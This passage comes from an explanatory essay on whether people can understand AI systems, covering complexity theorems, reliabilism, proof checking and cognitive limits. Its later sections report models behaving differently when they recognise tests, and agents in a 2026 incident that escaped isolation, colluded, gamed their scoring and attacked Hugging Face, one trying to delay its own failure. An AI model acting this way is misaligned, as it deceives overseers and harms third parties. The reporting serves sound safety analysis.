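But nobody could train a network to compute a typical function either. If a function's results follow no pattern, knowing a million of them doesn't help predict the next, and the network would do no better than guessing on new examples. Real networks do well on photographs and sentences that were not in their training data. The functions they learn come from a structured world, in which nearby pixels tend to match and sentences follow a grammar, so these functions must be among the rare ones whose regularities allow a shorter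 description.

This reply shows that the counting argument is not a proof about real AI systems, but the shorter description may still be too long for a person. A model with a trillion parameters at sixteen bits each would fill a billion of these pages, and a description a thousand times shorter would still fill a million. Lillicrap and Kording said researchers could not easily shrink image-recognition networks below 100,000 parameters, which would fill a hundred pages. Researchers would have to find out by experiment how far trained networks can be shrunk.

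A short description isn't always comprehensible either. A network with a thousand parameters can be written out in full on one page, but someone who read the page would see only a thousand numbers.

### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, connect the length of an explanation to how well the AI performs. They prove that an AI and its explanation can't meet all four of these conditions:

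| Condition | What it means in the proof |
|---|---|
| Complex environment | On average, even the shortest program that turns an input into the right answer is long |
| Good performance | The AI gives the right answers high probability |
| Interpretable explanation | The explanation is short |
| Complete faithfulness | A fixed program can calculate from the explanation the probability of every possible output, as precisely as anyone likes |

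Suzuki and Wang use shortness as a proxy for interpretability because interpretability has no agreed definition. They assume only that a very long explanation isn't interpretable, and don't claim that every short one is. A long, repetitive text, such as "01" written a million times, can be easy to follow, but it isn't a counterexample because a one-line program that produces it serves as a short explanation.

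Let *x* be an input, such as a request for a picture, and *y* the right answer. *Q*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the AI gives that answer, and *ℓ* is the length of the explanation in bits. *C*(*y*|*x*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *y* from *x*, a quantity known as conditional Kolmogorov complexity. Suzuki and Wang prove that

−log₂ *Q*(*y*|*x*) + *ℓ* + 2 log₂(*ℓ* + 1) ≥ *C*(*y*|*x*) + *c*,

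where *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on the AI, the input or the answer.

The proof turns the explanation into part of a program. Because the explanation is completely faithful, a computer can use it to calculate the AI's probabilities and give every possible answer a code word, with shorter words for more likely answers. The code word for *y* takes about −log₂ *Q*(*y*|*x*) bits, so an answer with a probability of one in eight gets a word of about three bits. The explanation, the code word and a fixed decoder together form a program that produces *y*. No such program can be shorter than *C*(*y*|*x*), so the explanation and the code word can't both be short when *y* is complex. The logarithm of *ℓ* accounts for the few extra bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

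Suppose that the shortest program for the right answer takes 1,000,000 bits and the explanation takes one page, or 16,000 bits. Ignoring the constant, the code word needs about 984,000 bits, so the AI's chance of giving the right answer is at most about 1 in 2^984,000. If the AI gave the right answer half the time, the code word would take one bit, but the explanation would fill more than sixty pages.

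The same inequality, averaged over inputs and right answers, shows that the four conditions cannot all be met at once. It also applies to explanations of a network's internal workings, because Suzuki and Wang can count the internal states as part of the output.

People can avoid the result by giving up any one condition. In a simple environment, such as one where the right answer is always to repeat the input, a perfect AI has a one-line explanation. A bank could replace a complex model with a less accurate one that is simple enough for its staff to explain exactly. Suzuki and Wang expect that in most uses people will want good performance and short explanations in a complex world, so they will have to accept explanations that are not completely faithful.

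The proof covers less than this advice might suggest. It sets no useful minimum length for explaining a single loan decision, because a program that prints "yes" or "no" is always tiny. It gives a minimum for the bank's whole policy only if we treat the list of all possible applications as one input and the list of all decisions as one answer.

Complexity that comes from chance doesn't require a long explanation either. Usually, no program much shorter than a million bits can produce a given record of a million fair coin tosses, yet "each toss is fair" fully describes the best predictor. That predictor gives every such record a probability of 1 in 2^1,000,000, so the code word already accounts for all the complexity. Suzuki and Wang point out that this doesn't happen in general. The result therefore matters most where the right answers are complex and a good AI can still predict them much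 better than chance.

It is unclear whether language and images are like that. Suzuki and Wang concede that nobody can calculate the complexity of such environments in practice, and that a short program that did the job well would remove the conflict. They doubt that one exists, because nobody could make computers write good text before large language models. That makes a short program unlikely, but failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists, since nobody had published the transformer, the fairly compact design those models use, before 2017.

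### Short rules and long computations

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who founded a software company, argues that even a very short description of a system may not help people understand it. His favourite example, which he calls Rule 30, colours a grid one row at a time. Each cell's colour depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. The new cell is black if the left cell of those three is black and the other two are white, or if the left cell is white and at least one of the others is black. If the first row has a single black cell, the first four rows are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111, where 1 is black and 0 is white.

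After a few hundred rows, much of the pattern produced by Rule 30 looks random, although the rule is deterministic. Nobody knows a much better way to find the colour of the middle cell in the millionth row than working through the rows before it. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram called a process computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its outcome with much less work than running it. He had no proof that Rule 30 is irreducible, and in 2019 he offered a prize for settling a version of the question.

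His 2024 essay "What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?" extended the idea to neural networks. He thinks training assembles pieces of irreducible computation that happen to do the job, much as a builder might make a wall from stones found lying around. If so, a network may work well even though no explanation of how it works would make sense to people. The length of a system's description would then be the wrong measure of how hard it is to understand, since Rule 30 can be described in a few lines. Yampolskiy cites work by José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues that makes the same distinction between how much information something contains and how hard it is to understand.

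Wolfram's essay is about very small models, and it doesn't show that large language models work this way. He also holds that irreducible processes always contain pockets of reducibility, where a shortcut exists. Even Rule 30 has regular stripes along its left edge. Nobody can predict the path of each molecule in the air, but people understand why hot air rises. De Regt's standard doesn't require exact calculation, so by that standard someone could understand a great deal about a network even if she could find its exact output only by running it.

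### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch denies that there is a limit to what people can understand. *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) starts from the fact that a computer with a small set of basic operations can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch argues that the human brain has the same universality, and that people are also universal explainers, able to create any explanation that anything else can. An AI might be faster or hold more in memory, but in his view people can make up the difference with paper and their own computers. He considers the claim that part of the world lies beyond human explanation little better than an appeal to magic.

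Yampolskiy doubts the first step, because human computation is in practice much more restricted than an ideal computer's. Someone who checks in her head whether the brackets in a very long formula match will eventually lose count. But she can do it with a pencil, so the objection only defeats a claim about unaided brains, which Deutsch doesn't make.

Deutsch has a harder time showing that people who can run a program can also understand it. Because computers are universal, people could do a network's arithmetic, but it doesn't follow that they could create an explanation of the network. His evidence that they could is the success of science over the past few centuries. That record can contain only explanations that people found, so it can't show whether there are others they could never find.

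People have limited time and memory, as Deutsch acknowledges, and these limits are what matter in practice even if he is right in principle. Reading a trillion parameters at one a second would take about 31,700 years. Ten thousand people sharing the work could finish in just over three years, but each would have read a hundred million numbers without learning what the parameters do together.

Suzuki and Wang similarly calculate that a person reading nonstop at a normal speed would take in about four billion bits a year. At that rate, reading a model with a billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, would take four years. Memorising it would be much harder. The record for memorising pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

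Physicists can understand a gas without tracking each molecule because they have a short theory of gases. Deutsch could cite this in reply, but universality doesn't guarantee that every network has a similarly short theory. His optimism therefore depends on networks having structure that lets people leave out most of the detail.

### What an incomplete account can do

The counting argument and the four-condition result establish that no account of a sufficiently complex function can be complete, exact and short. Demichelis (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, using a Jorge Luis Borges story in which cartographers draw a map as large as the empire it depicts, and later generations find it useless. A map helps because it leaves things out, and Demichelis thinks people should likewise give up on full transparency and rely on partial interpretations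 of AI.

Such interpretations can still be very useful. Demichelis describes an image classifier that came to associate wolves with snow because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow. The explanation "It looks for snow" leaves out nearly everything about how the network computes its answer. But a person can use it to predict that the network may miss a wolf on grass and mistake a dog in snow for a wolf, and to decide what sort of photographs to add to the training set.

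Suzuki and Wang consider only completely faithful explanations, and leave the limits on almost faithful ones to future work. The theorems therefore don't show whether a one-page explanation could capture most of what a particular network does or hardly any of it.

How much an account of an AI system needs to capture depends on what people want to use it for. Suppose a network with twenty yes/no inputs controls the lock on a safe, and an engineer's account of the network is right for every combination of inputs except one. The account is more than 99.9999 per cent accurate, but if that one combination opens the safe for a thief, the account has missed what the engineer needed to know.

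## The view that reliability can stand in for understanding

Most people who take a lift couldn't explain how its brakes work, but they have good reason to trust them. Some philosophers think people can treat AI systems the same way. On their view, if a system gives the right answers often enough, and people have good evidence that it does, they can use it without knowing how it works. The limits on human understanding would then matter much less.

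### Competence without comprehension

Termites build mounds with ventilation shafts, although no termite has a plan of the mound. Daniel Dennett called this "competence without comprehension". In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he traced the idea to Charles Darwin, who explained how natural selection could produce well-designed organisms without a designer, and to Alan Turing, who showed that a machine could do arithmetic without knowing what a number is. In 1868 a critic complained that, on Darwin's theory, a maker could build a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how, which Dennett thought was a correct description of the theory.

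Training a neural network fits this pattern, since the procedure needs only a measure of error. But termites build well in the conditions in which earlier termites survived, and may not build well in other conditions. Dennett himself worried that people would overestimate how much their thinking tools comprehend, and give those tools authority far beyond their competence.

People have also built machines they didn't understand. The newsletter Hyperdimensional compares neural networks to steam engines, which people knew worked long before they knew why. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the first theory of how much work an engine can get from heat in 1824. In between, engineers such as John Smeaton improved engines by changing one part at a time and recording the result.

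Boilers often exploded, and in 1865 an explosion aboard the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than a thousand people. Other engineers could still learn from a disaster on that scale. But tinkering could not show them, as Carnot's theory did, that the temperatures an engine works between limit its efficiency, however well it is built.

### A wheel that got faster

Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) tested in a laboratory whether people can improve a device without understanding it better. The device was a four-spoked wheel that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. Each spoke carried a weight with 12 possible positions, so there were 12⁴ = 20,736 possible wheels.

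Two things determine how fast such a wheel covers the track. Weights close to the axle give it a low moment of inertia, which makes it easier to spin. A centre of mass that starts off high and towards the downhill side gives it a better initial push. The best wheels balance the two, because moving a weight outwards to shift the centre of mass also raises the moment of inertia.

The researchers put 70 students in France into 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster. Everyone after the first in a chain could see the last two wheels the previous student had built, along with their speeds. The students' pay depended partly on how well the next person did, so they had a reason to pass on good wheels.

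After building, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster, or whether they would be equally fast. The wheels differed in moment of inertia in five pairs and in centre of mass in the other five. This task is close to the first practical test of understanding, which asks people to predict the effect of a change.

| | First student in the chain | Fifth student in the chain |
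|---|---|---|
| Average speed of the last wheel (metres per hour) | 123.6 | 145.7 |
| Average number of correct predictions out of ten | 4.60 | 4.47 |

The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154 metres per hour, so the chains closed about 70% of the gap to that speed. The students' understanding did not improve. It stayed somewhat better than guesswork; a student guessing among the three answers would get about 3.3 right.

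In another 14 chains, each student also wrote down a theory of the wheel for the next student. Speeds rose at about the same rate, and understanding again barely changed, although the last students in these chains did slightly better on the predictions. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only 6 received one that covered both causes. For 15 the theory covered only inertia, for 17 only the centre of mass, and for 18 neither. Students who inherited a theory about one cause mostly built wheels that fitted it, and then did better on questions about that cause and worse on questions about the other.

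Olivier Morin, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, admired the experiment but thought it left a role for causal understanding. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, he pointed out that the students avoided adjustments that would obviously slow the wheel, so their tinkering was not random. Each chain made only 25 attempts, so these rough intuitions probably mattered a good deal.

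The conditions also suited trial and error unusually well. A bad wheel cost a student a little money and less than a minute. The timer measured exactly what the students wanted to improve, and the track never changed. A company can improve a spam filter in much the same way, because a misfiled message does little harm and users soon report it. Engineers can't improve the controls of a power station through repeated failures, because each failure could do serious harm.

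### Drugs without mechanisms

Doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work, even when mistakes are dangerous. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that they prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They have prescribed lithium for half a century to steady patients' moods, though how it works is still uncertain. London argues that doctors should therefore accept an accurate AI system even if nobody can explain its diagnoses.

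London thinks the results of careful trials are often more trustworthy than the theories that would explain them. For a long time, surgeons removed as much tissue as they could from women with breast cancer, because their theory of the disease implied that this would stop it returning. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Researchers also gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. They stopped the trial early because those people developed more cancer and died more often than those who took neither supplement. In his view, a hospital that prefers a less accurate system because its staff can follow the reasoning risks patients' lives.

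London proposes that regulators approve each system only for the tasks on which researchers have tested it, much as they approve a drug for particular illnesses, so that doctors don't trust a system just because it scores well. He also wants researchers to compare each system with existing care in trials that follow patients forward in time, and hospitals to keep auditing it afterwards.

He discusses a network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It ranked patients with asthma as being at lower risk than others, which was correct because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The prediction could help doctors find patients who tend to die despite standard care. But a doctor who sent asthmatics home because of their low scores might kill them. Using the network safely therefore requires knowing why the asthmatics survived, which is causal knowledge of the hospital, though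 not necessarily of the network.

A randomised trial also provides causal knowledge. Because researchers assign the drug at random, they can attribute a difference between the groups to the drug. They learn what effect it has without learning how it works. London's examples therefore show that people can manage without knowing the mechanism, but leave open whether they can manage without any causal knowledge.

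Other writers accept London's history but not his conclusion. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that physicians should avoid straightforward uses of opaque AI, and calls London's argument the best objection to that view. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that when hospitals use AI to allocate scarce treatment, fairness requires an explanation as well as accuracy. A patient who loses a place in intensive care may reasonably want to know why, and the system's average accuracy doesn't explain the decision.

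Doctors also need to know what to do when they disagree with a system. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) finds that deferring to whichever has the better record is insufficient for now. A record of average performance may not apply to the patient in front of the doctor, and a developer may have updated the system since the trial, whereas a drug like aspirin remains the same molecule.

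### What makes a process reliable

The most developed version of the view began with computer simulations. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) accept Humphreys's point that nobody can follow every step of a large simulation, but deny that scientists must do so to be entitled to believe its results. Their theory, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared this to making espresso. A bad machine may produce a good cup by luck, but a good cup from a reliable machine makes it likely that tomorrow's will be good too.

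Goldman's theory doesn't require the believer to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek are stricter, and expect a researcher who trusts a method of checking simulations to be able to give reasons for trusting it. They describe four sources of evidence:

- Engineers verify that the program solves its equations correctly, and validate its results against measurements.
- Researchers build several different models and see whether they agree, as one team did with two simulations of an epidemic in Italy.
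- The method has a history of successes and failures.
- Experts judge the model and its results, which on its own is rather weak evidence.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and explains why high accuracy isn't enough. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 ID photographs to distinguish criminals from other people. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggested that the first result reflected a real pattern in the photographs.

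Durán argues that Wu and Zhang still had no justification for concluding from someone's face that they were a criminal. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, critics of the study, suspected that the network had mostly learned to detect smiles, since the two groups' photographs came from different sources. Testing the network on more photographs from the same sources would not have revealed this.

Durán therefore counts a system's fit with established scientific knowledge, and its acceptance by research communities after scrutiny, as evidence of reliability. This makes the theory more plausible, but it also requires some of the understanding that reliability was supposed to replace. People can reject the face classifier without looking inside it because they know something about faces and crime. They won't have that check when an AI system makes discoveries in a field that nobody understands well.

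### Certified but not grasped

In mathematics, a proof checker can give people stronger grounds for trust than a good track record. It is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. The part that does the checking can be small enough for experts to examine thoroughly, however long the proof is. Someone who trusts that part can accept a proof of millions of lines even if nobody understands it.

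The checker guarantees that the formal statement is true, as long as the checker and the computer work properly and the axioms are sound. It can't establish that the statement matches what people meant.

Suppose a programmer wants a routine that sorts lists of numbers, and she specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A routine that always returns an empty list satisfies this requirement, and a proof checker will certify it. She also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each as many times as it appears there.

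Such mistakes can be hard to spot. Anyone can prove that every even prime greater than 2 is divisible by 7, because there are no such primes. A theorem whose assumptions contradict each other is true for the same reason, and in a long theorem the contradiction may go unnoticed. Notation can also mislead. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 when both are natural numbers, which have no negatives, so a formula may not mean what a mathematician would expect.

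A person who relies on a proof checker can skip the proof but still has to understand the statement and the definitions it uses. This saves a lot of work in mathematics, where a one-line statement may need a very long proof. It helps less with AI systems, because much of what people want from them is hard to state formally. For example, nobody has written a definition of "does not mislead the user" that a proof checker could use. Durán and Formanek draw a similar distinction between verification, which compares a program with its mathematical model, and validation, which compares the model with the world. Proof checking does the first but can't show whether the model matches the world.

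### What a passed test shows

For most AI systems, people have to rely on tests. Suppose a system passes 3,000 tests in a row. A system that fails once in every 1,000 uses would do that about 5 per cent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so evaluators can be fairly confident that the true failure rate is no higher than that. But if people use the system a million times a day, it could still fail 1,000 times a day.

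Even this modest conclusion assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations in which people will use the system. Demichelis notes that an algorithm can do very well on standardised tests and badly in real use, where it has to handle combinations that were not in its training data. He describes an image generator that added a human arm whenever someone asked for a dumbbell, because every training photograph of a dumbbell showed someone holding it. People can add such cases to their tests once they have thought of them, but knowing which ones to add takes some insight into the system.

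Nick Chater and Simon Myers, writing for Warwick Business School, suggest questioning AI systems the way people question one another. People can't inspect each other's neurons, so they ask for reasons, change an assumption to see whether the answer changes, and compare today's statement with yesterday's. This cross-examination works even though people often invent reasons for their behaviour after the fact. Chater and Myers concede that a capable system might pass all these checks and still be unreliable, or even be trying to deceive its questioner.

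There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported training models not to act covertly, for example by withholding information. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's model o3 fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent across a set of tests. However, the models often wrote in their chain of thought, the reasoning they produce before answering, that someone was probably testing them. The researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common, and they couldn't rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

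Later that month, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being tested in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit. In February 2026, Apollo's evaluators saw so many such remarks from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that they didn't expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. These reports cover only what models write, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

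More testing won't solve this problem. A model might misbehave in 1 per cent of ordinary uses but never when it recognises a test. If it recognised nine tests out of ten, evaluators would see about 3 failures in 3,000 tests instead of 30. Running 30,000 tests would only make them more confident in a failure rate that is ten times too low. Drug trials don't have this problem because a drug can't detect that it is being tested.

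### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using cybersecurity problems to test AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Its staff intended each agent to work in isolation, but Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* reports that about 1,200 agents found an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

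Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that some of the problems OpenAI's evaluators used to measure the agents' abilities were impossible. The agents found ways to cheat, tried to get the automated scoring system to accept the results, and divided up the work of learning how to exploit that system. The attack on Hugging Face became part of this effort.

OpenAI invited outside investigators to examine what had happened. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describe six days of work on the company's premises in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They state that, apart from exceptions they note, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

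They reconstructed the broad course of events, including how the agents communicated and roughly how many joined in. They also concluded that the agents were probably trying to find out how the scoring system worked. Mother Jones describes an excerpt in which an agent wrote that it should obey the collective, then tried to delay before going along with an experiment that would cause its own failure. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra calls the incident a major warning shot.

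But the investigators couldn't read the whole record. If three people had divided the messages and files equally and worked eight hours a day for six days, each would have had about seven seconds per item. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had cooperated in the attack, to search the data. They found it unreliable at this, but judged that doing the work by hand would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. They did not notice it lying, and were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

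The records could be misleading. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

METR has since called for deeper independent investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions METR wants answered, such as whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address its causes. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Six days of work produced a fairly detailed description of the agents' conduct, but OpenAI would need answers to these causal questions to know whether a remedy will work on the next model.

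### The reliabilist's reply

A reliabilist can say that the incident shows a failure of reliability, which is what people applying the theory should look for. Durán and Formanek count past failures as evidence, so OpenAI now has strong reasons to distrust both the agents and the barriers that were meant to isolate them. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) likewise holds that a reliable process gives people only defeasible reasons to act on its outputs, meaning reasons that new evidence can overturn. This is a fair defence of the theory, but a safety policy based on it works only if people survive the failure that leads them to withdraw their trust.

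Evaluators can also improve their methods by making tests more like ordinary use, testing agents in groups as well as singly, and continuing to monitor systems after release. But the monitors need to be checked too. Durán and Formanek say that trust in a simulation depends on a chain of reliable processes, each supporting the next, and admit that they can't say where the chain ends. In the Hugging Face investigation, one link in such a chain was a model that had taken part in the attack.

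Adding monitors helps if they fail independently. If two monitors each miss one attack in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. If they are copies of the same model with the same blind spots, both may still miss one in ten. To tell which is the case, people need either a long record of attacks or some knowledge of why the monitors fail.

Reliabilists add that understanding can mislead. Surgeons who thought they understood breast cancer performed needlessly severe operations, and students who inherited half a theory of the wheel became worse at predicting the effects of the other half. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* reports that doctors may trust models too much when they come with explanations, and seem less able to notice and correct the models' major errors. These are good reasons to test explanations as strictly as systems. But the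 surgeons had a false theory and the students an incomplete one, so neither case shows that people would be better off without a correct explanation.

Liu and Xu (2025) argue the opposite in *Human-controllable AI*: people control an AI system only if they understand how it makes decisions and can intervene when it goes wrong. They would still vary the amount of human involvement with the risk. An AI system may handle routine data entry alone and make shopping suggestions under supervision, while a person must make the final decision about surgery or weapons. This seems a sensible compromise, since it lets people rely on results where mistakes do little harm. But someone has to judge the risk in advance and may get it wrong, as OpenAI's staff did when they thought they were running a test on isolated agents.

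## How much complexity people and groups can grasp

Anyone who judges whether an AI system is safe to use has to consider several interacting factors. Psychologists have found that a person can handle only a small number of such factors at once. People get around this limit by learning patterns, drawing diagrams and dividing up the work, but these methods suit some kinds of complexity much better than others.

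### About four variables at once

Suppose a drug helps women more than men. Its effect depends on the patient's sex, so two variables interact. If the gap between women and men is wider among the old than the young, three variables interact, and if that difference depends on diet, four do. Nobody can find such a pattern by looking at one variable at a time.

In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and three colleagues tested how many interacting variables people can process at once. They showed graphs of interactions between made-up variables to 30 academics who were used to reading this sort of data, and asked them to complete sentences describing the graphs. The academics became significantly slower and less accurate when the number of variables rose from three to four, and with five they did no better than chance. The press release *How Much Can Your Mind Keep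 Track Of?* (2005) reports that some of them said "I kept losing information", even though they had the graphs to look at.

This was a small study of one kind of problem, but other work gives similar numbers. *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* puts the limit at two related things for most two-year-olds, three for most five-year-olds and four for young adults. *The Magical Mystery Four* reports that young adults can hold three to five meaningful items in working memory, the store people use while thinking.

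Psychologists still disagree about what causes the limit, and *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* lists at least seven theories. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) asked people to remember lists of words and tested them on one word at a time. With longer lists, people more often gave the wrong word from the list but rarely gave a word that wasn't on it. They remembered the words but forgot which went where. If the same is true of engineers, they may know every part of a machine and still lose track of which parts affect which.

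According to the University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked, overloaded workers may fall back on a simpler version of the task that leaves something out, and this is most likely under time pressure or when circumstances combine in unusual ways. Those are often the conditions in which a person supervising an AI system would have to step in.

### Overestimating one's own understanding

People are also poor judges of how much they understand. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study in which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this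 overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth and found that it was larger for causal mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

One likely cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with understanding its mechanism. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could easily mistake knowing how to use it for understanding its mechanism.

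Newer experiments have also found the illusion, but the fall in people's ratings of their own understanding is harder to interpret than it first seemed. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, ran three experiments with 831 people in all. People who tried to explain how a zip works also lowered their ratings for things they hadn't explained, such as how snow forms. Even people who copied out a description of a room lowered their ratings, though only about half as much in the experiment that measured this most directly. So part of the fall comes from being asked twice, and part seems to come from a general loss of confidence rather than from discovering a particular gap.

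A hopeful claim about the illusion of understanding has held up less well. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that people became less extreme in their political views after trying to explain how policies work. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the experiments with over 1,000 people and published the result as *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*. People who discover that they don't understand something may not change their views.

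*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists probably overrate their understanding too. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, replies that every scientific explanation is incomplete, and that scientists can expose their own illusions by stating their predictions in advance and writing their theories as formal models. This seems right, and is another reason to test people's understanding of AI rather than rely on their confidence.

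### People entering and leaving a shop

Some mistakes have little to do with how many variables a person can hold in mind. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) gave graduate students at MIT and Harvard a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute for 30 minutes. All the students had studied calculus. About 95 per cent could say when the most people entered and when the most left, but far fewer could say when the store was fullest or emptiest.

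No calculation is necessary. The store fills up as long as more people enter than leave, so it is fullest when the lines for people entering and leaving cross. In a shorter version, the crowd grows by 12 people up to that point and then shrinks by 24, so the store is emptiest at the end.

Cronin and colleagues tried to remove every obvious excuse for getting this wrong:

| What they changed | Who took part | Correct on when the store was fullest | Correct on when it was emptiest |
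|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 173 graduate students | 44% | 31% |
| Showed only 12 minutes, as a line graph, bars, a table or text | 264 graduate students | 56% | 46% |
| Told some people it was water in a bath or the distance between two cars | 47 undergraduates | 28% | 26% |
| Let people leave early if they got everything right (first attempt) | 32 undergraduates | 16% | 13% |
| Gave people a very simple example first | 37 undergraduates | 27% | 38% |

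The groups came from different universities, so comparing the rows doesn't show which change helped most. Within each experiment, the changes made little or no difference. In the very simple example, ten people entered and five left every minute, starting from an empty store. Nearly half the participants got it wrong, mostly by writing that the store held 5 people throughout instead of 5, then 10, 15, 20 and 25.

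Another 282 students had to draw the number of people in the store over time, and 46 per cent drew the wrong shape. Most of those copied the shape of the line for people entering or of the difference between the two lines. Cronin and colleagues call this habit of expecting a total to have the same shape as the flow into it the correlation heuristic.

The same mistake could mislead a company that uses AI to write software. If AI adds 1,000 lines of code a day and the staff learn 600, the amount of code nobody understands grows by 400 lines a day. If AI slows to 800 lines, that amount still grows by 200 lines a day, but a manager may think it is shrinking.

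Critics blame part of the failure on how researchers pose the problem. In *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task design*, about 80 per cent of participants solved stock-flow problems presented only in words. *Using pictograms improves the understanding of Stock-Flow Systems* reports that small pictures work much better than line graphs. Cronin's text version hadn't helped, but it listed 12 pairs of numbers. It seems that many people can reason about accumulation when the format suits them, but don't recognise when they need to.

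### Running a town

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner gave people much larger systems to manage. In his best-known experiment, 48 participants each spent ten simulated years as the all-powerful mayor of Lohhausen, a small town that owned a watch factory. The simulation had well over a thousand variables, including taxes, housing, factory output and residents' satisfaction. Some participants left the town prosperous, while others ruined it.

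In *The Logic of Failure* (1989), Dörner compares participants who acted as mayors in a simulation. The successful ones asked why things happened and tested their guesses, while the others treated their guesses as facts and either jumped from topic to topic or concentrated on one favorite project. In another simulation, participants tried to help the people of Tanaland, an imaginary region of Africa. Many dealt with the immediate problems by improving food and medical care but ignored the population growth that followed, until the population outgrew the food supply and people starved.

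Dörner's finding that intelligence tests barely predicted who would govern well hasn't held up. In 2015, Matthias Stadler and colleagues pooled later studies of such simulations and found an average correlation of about 0.43 between intelligence and performance. We also can't tell from Dörner's comparison whether asking "why" made people better mayors or better mayors asked it more. The experiments do show that many people handle a large connected system badly even with full control and plenty of time.

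### Patterns and pictures

Chess masters seem to hold far more than four things in mind. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a good club player and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each. The master could put about 16 of the roughly 25 pieces back in the right place, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage disappeared.

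The chess master was chunking, which means treating several familiar items as one unit. A castled king with its pawns took up one place in his memory instead of five or so. Fernand Gobet and Simon later pooled about a dozen studies and found that masters remember even random positions slightly better than weaker players, probably because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance. This supports the chunking explanation.

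People can also invent chunks, which Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, calls recoding. The row 101100111010 has twelve digits, but someone who reads each group of three as a binary number only has to remember 5472. Koon gives "pneumonia" and "inflation" as examples of single words that stand for a detailed subject, and suggests that AI tools should give explanations in chunks their users already have.

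Learning enough chunks to become an expert takes a long time. Simon and Kevin Gilmartin estimated that a chess master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns, and most masters need about ten years of practice. Chess has kept the same rules for centuries, but someone who studies AI models may find that some of the patterns she has learned no longer apply when a new model comes out.

Diagrams help in another way. Jill Larkin and Simon pointed out in 1987 that two displays can contain the same information but take different amounts of work to use. A list of every pair of neighbouring stations on a railway contains as much information as a map, but a passenger who knows how to read the map can find her route much faster on it. Peebles and Ali (2015), in *Expert interpretation of bar and line graphs*, found that switching between bars and lines affected novices' reading of a graph more than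 experts'.

### What training can change

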